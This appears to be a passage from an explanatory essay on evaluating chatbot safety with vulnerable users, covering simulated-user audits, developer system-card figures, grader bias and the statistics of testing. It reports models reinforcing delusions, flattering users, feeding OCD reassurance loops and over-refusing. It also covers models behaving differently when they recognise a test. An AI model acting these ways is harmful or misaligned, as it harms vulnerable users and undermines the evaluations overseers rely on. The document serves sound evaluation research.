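Models showed the most concerning behaviour with users experiencing psychosis or mania, and concern also rose fastest in those conversations. Depression and insecure attachment came in between. OCD had the lowest average, but models did worse when a user with OCD wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky, which in this profile meant making their rituals more efficient. If someone asks for the quickest order to check the taps, windows and oven every night, a model might give them a checklist that makes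 the compulsion easier to keep up. Transluce found the same weakness in suicidal crises, where models treated the user's situation as a practical task.

Even the low average for OCD is less comforting than it looks, because it comes from the overall rating of concern, for which the grader's examples were deception, endorsing harmful actions and severe sycophancy. Answering a question about a lump politely and accurately for the sixth time is none of these. When the researchers looked at the kinds of harm in each conversation, OCD leaned towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance. A model could therefore get a good overall score while keeping a user's cycle of reassurance-seeking going.

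The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1.0 for concern and GPT-5 about 3.0, while xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke mistakes, these scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### Eighteen real cases

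An auditor who invents profiles may overlook ways people have actually been harmed. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started instead from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 user groups, defined by age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios.

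In one of the homicide cases, a man became attached to a chatbot, grieved when the service changed, and turned on his family and the police. One variation kept the chatbot's central failure, reinforcing the user's beliefs without testing them, but made the user a teenager arguing with his carers about limits on his devices.

The researchers wrote each user's messages to follow a clinical model of how the condition gets worse. In the addiction scenarios, for example, the user moves from excessive use to failed attempts to stop, and eventually to chronic dependence. Four models replied to every scenario, producing 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini then sorted the replies by whether they made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It left out 17,246 opening turns that only set the scene. Of the remaining 139,808 replies, 53% made further harm less likely, 37% made it more likely and 10% did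 neither.

The 37% is not an estimate of how often real replies harm people, because all the scenarios were derived from cases that ended badly and the clinical model required the simulated users to deteriorate. "Worse" is the grader's opinion of a reply, since no real person's health could change. The grader knew the scenario but saw none of the earlier conversation, so it would have missed harm that came only from repetition.

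The study is more useful for finding weak points. In certain high-risk scenarios, some models made matters worse in more than 70% of replies, and models tended to do worse with elderly users. A developer could turn the study's 15 failure patterns into tests. The addiction scenarios are also a rare attempt to simulate a compulsive pattern.

### What developers report

The most quoted figures come from the update to GPT-5 that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI measured it in three ways.

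| Area | Automatic test: replies that met OpenAI's standards, August version to October version | Clinicians' ratings: undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic: estimated change in substandard replies since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) | about 80% fewer |

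Each automatic test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This is a sensible way to find problems, but it exaggerates improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. A test made only of the first model's failures would score the first model at 0% and the second at 100%, although neither is better.

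The clinicians' ratings are more modest and probably more informative, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 92% score is the share of replies that a grader model found consistent with OpenAI's policy. Given how often clinicians disagreed, it can't also be the share that any given clinician would approve. OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad replies to train the model and to measure it, so an omission in the guides would affect both the training and the score.

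OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report accompanying the release, gives August 2026 results from tests in which simulated users try to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy in 98.1% of its messages about psychosis and mania, 96.1% of those about emotional reliance and 90.1% of those about self-harm. The model it replaced had scored 96.7% on self-harm, so the share of violating messages tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies in trials with live users. It promised to investigate the discrepancy between the test and live results.

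Both results could be right. The simulated conversations are much harder than ordinary ones, and OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards in the finished product. But live experiments can miss a real decline when the relevant conversations are rare. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported using a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how a release would change the amount of disallowed content. The method is meant to narrow this kind of gap between simulated and live results.

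The August scores also measure compliance per message, not per conversation. If a model complied in 90.1% of its messages and its mistakes occurred at random, only about 35% of ten-message conversations would be free of violations (0.901¹⁰). Mistakes probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real figure should be higher, but the card doesn't report it.

The August card was the first to give separate scores for users under 18. On eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol met the stricter standard for teenagers 80.8% of the time, up from 63.5%. The 80.8% was its lowest score for teenagers, which fits the earlier evidence that safeguards for eating disorders lag behind those for suicide.

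OpenAI has continued to report tests with simulated users, first in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and then in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The second, from October, added results on MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. OpenAI warns against drawing a trend from the scores in successive cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change.

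### Continuing a conversation that has gone wrong

Anthropic's figures from December 2025 show how much a score depends on the kind of test. On single messages that showed clear suicide risk, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%. In simulated conversations, the scores were 86% and 56%.

Anthropic's third test replayed real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. In some of them, an older Claude model had responded badly. A newer model had to take over partway through, treating the earlier replies as its own. This is difficult because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

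The models did much worse in a similar replay for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations, not just ones in which Claude had been sycophantic, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic suspects a trade-off between friendliness and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

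In Anthropic's simulated conversations, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A model can therefore avoid starting to flatter someone but still fail to stop once the flattery has begun, as it would need to do for a user who has already spent three weeks on a formula.

### Why a good score can mislead

The most common weakness in these tests is that they are too short. Ten exchanges are enough to detect some drift, but Allan Brooks's transcripts run to more than a million words. In an experiment that helps explain the drift, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The model's later replies were less concerning than in the original, and the difference was still there after five exchanges. A bad reply evidently makes the next one more likely, and a test of ten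 exchanges can capture only the start of that effect.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. The doctors in the audit considered 80% of the simulated messages broadly plausible or genuine, but that doesn't show that the simulated users behave like real people. Real users stop replying, change the subject, or come back days later with the same question. A simulated user with OCD feels no relief when the assistant answers, so it can't show whether the answer made the urge to ask return sooner.

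A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a model recognised that it was being audited, but a model might notice without writing that it had. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously enough to include a section in the GPT-6 Astra card on metagaming in evaluations, which broadly means reasoning about the test or its grading instead of the task. Replayed conversations are probably harder to recognise because real people wrote the user's side.

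Grader models also make mistakes, some of them systematic. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models grade conversations that included their own, each rated its own replies less severely than the other three did, by an average of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. In the main audit, no model graded its own replies, but the grader and the best-scoring model both came from Anthropic. When GPT-5 was both the simulated user and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9 instead of 1.0, still the lowest of any model.

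A grader's random mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 2% of conversations, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but wrongly fails 5% of the good conversations. The reported failure rate will be 6.5%. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.8%, so a real improvement looks like noise. Having people recheck every conversation the grader fails would solve much of this by removing the false alarms.

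### Graders who don't know the user

A grader also needs information about the user who received the reply. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *Safe for Whom?*. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A grader model then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

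For highly vulnerable clients, the scores for the same replies fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For clients with low vulnerability, the replies scored 5 to 6, so the generic score was, if anything, slightly too low. At medium vulnerability, financial advice scored about the same as its generic score, while health advice dropped by about a point.

Having users say more about themselves did not fully close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, but the gap remained in both.

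The study is exploratory, and the researchers didn't check the grader against human judges. A grader that has read that someone is poor, ill and isolated might give any reply a lower score. But scores dropped for highly vulnerable clients with all three models and on both subjects, so the drop is probably real, though its measured size may be wrong.

In the first experiment the models knew nothing about the client, so a model could give a reply that was dangerous for that person, and score low, while still following its specification. A good test of a context-dependent specification would therefore grade each reply twice. A grader with the full profile would judge whether the reply was safe for this user, and a grader with only the conversation would judge whether the model followed its specification. If a reply is unsafe but compliant, the developer needs a better specification or a product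 that gives the model more information, because retraining the model to follow the existing specification won't help.

### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose a model is tested in 300 conversations about suicide and never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. When no test fails, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, an approximation called the rule of three.

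Even a 1% failure rate can mean many failures on a large service. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 1.8 million such people each week. If each of them had one such conversation, a 1% failure rate would mean 18,000 failures a week.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a week in 1.8 million conversations |
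|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 180,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 18,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,800 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 180 |

A benchmark can include many tests overall but too few of any one behaviour. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, report 48,540 simulated conversations across ten models and 809 measures of behaviour, or six conversations per measure for each model. If a model passes all six, its true failure rate could still be 39%. Combining many measures can still provide some evidence about broad areas of behaviour, but the benchmark can't show that a model reliably follows one particular rule.

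The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conversations people actually have. Adversarial tests are harder than the average conversation, so their failure rate overstates the everyday rate. If the tests leave out a kind of user, running more of them won't show how the model treats that user. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that three runs of the same profile on the same model tended to get similar scores, so repeating a test adds less evidence than it seems to. For example, 300 conversations with ten simulated people provide much less evidence than one conversation each with 300 different ones.

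A developer can't have clinicians read the results of 30,000 tests for every rule. It can use grader models for most of the results, have clinicians review failures and borderline cases, and test most heavily where a single mistake could kill someone. For a rule about reassurance, a failure rate of 1% would be excellent, since reassuring someone about a lump one extra time does little harm.

### Changing only the user's condition

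Most of these tests mainly count failures with vulnerable users, so a model that treated everybody as a patient would do very well on them. To verify a specification that requires different behaviour in different conditions, a tester needs pairs of conversations that are identical except for the condition. The model should change its behaviour only in the conversation where the condition is present. For the drafted rule on reassurance and similar cases, the pairs might look like this.

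| First version | Second version | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already asked about the same lump five times | The user has asked five unrelated questions | The assistant limits reassurance only in the first |
| The user asks about the lump again | The user now has trouble swallowing | The second user gets a medical answer at once |
| A first question from someone who mentions having OCD | The same question without the diagnosis | Both users get a full answer |
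| A request for betting tips after the user disclosed a gambling problem | The same request with no disclosure | The assistant declines only in the first |
| The gambling disclosure came five messages ago | It came a hundred messages ago | The assistant declines in both |

The third pair checks that a diagnosis alone doesn't change how the assistant treats someone, and the last checks whether an early disclosure affects the assistant's responses less as the conversation continues.

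Suppose a tester runs 200 versions of the first pair. The model limits reassurance in 190 of the conversations with a loop, but also in 60 of those without one. Testing only the conversations with a loop would give a success rate of 95%. The pairs also show that 30% of ordinary users got the treatment meant for users in a loop, and since most users aren't in a loop, that error would affect far more people. Models also vary from run to run, so the tester should send each conversation twice to see how often the behaviour changes when the input doesn't.

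Existing studies contain parts of this design. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested their six aims with a psychologically healthy simulated user, and the models' behaviour was much less concerning. But the simulated users wrote their own messages, so the conversations differed in much more than the user's condition. Anthropic sends Claude harmless questions about suicide, such as requests related to prevention research, and reports that Opus 4.5 refuses only 0.075% of them. This test detects overcaution only when it leads to a refusal. No developer appears to have published paired results for reassurance seeking or gambling.

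Paired tests also have a weakness, because a model could learn to react to the words a tester uses to express a condition instead of the condition itself. If every manic user in the tests says "I haven't slept", the model may miss one who writes "sleep is for other people". The tester therefore needs many ways of expressing each condition, including some that the developer hasn't seen.

### Who can check from outside

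Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so outsiders need to be able to run their own tests. Anyone can do this through an API, which lets a program send messages directly to a model. But these tests leave out the system prompt, memory and safety filters that surround the model in the app. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models through an API and list this as a limitation.

Transluce had better access for its August 2026 evaluation, the broadest outside audit so far. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, and graded them for 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people discuss mental health with their products. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let it compare their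 APIs with their consumer apps.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports the developers' claim that their models have improved, though 36% is still alarming. Apart from crisis-resource banners, models were generally no safer in the app than through the API. This makes API tests by researchers with less access more credible for crises, where most of the evidence is in the conversation itself.

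Transluce depended on the companies' cooperation. So that others can judge its independence, it has published its transcripts, a template of the agreements it signed and a detailed account of its working conditions. In another audit, by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Microsoft's AI division paid for the doctors' ratings and employs the study's senior author, although none of the nine models was Microsoft's.

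Outsiders sometimes reach a very different verdict from the developer's. OpenAI reported strong results for teenagers in its August card. Two months later, as Bonifacic reported, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Both results could be accurate, since OpenAI scored a model on difficult prompts and Common Sense Media tested a product. The product test would be more useful to parents because a product includes the alerts and age settings they rely on.

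Detecting compulsive patterns requires more access than any of these auditors seems to have had, because a user may open a new chat for every question. Only the developer has the records that would show how many people return with the same fear and what the assistant tells them the tenth time. An auditor could write the analysis, and the developer could run it on stored conversations and return only the counts, so that no outsider reads anyone's messages.

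Outside audits can also come too late. By the time Transluce ran its audit, companies had removed GPT-4o and other models of its generation from their consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through the API, so nobody outside the companies can now find out how those models behaved in the products most people used.
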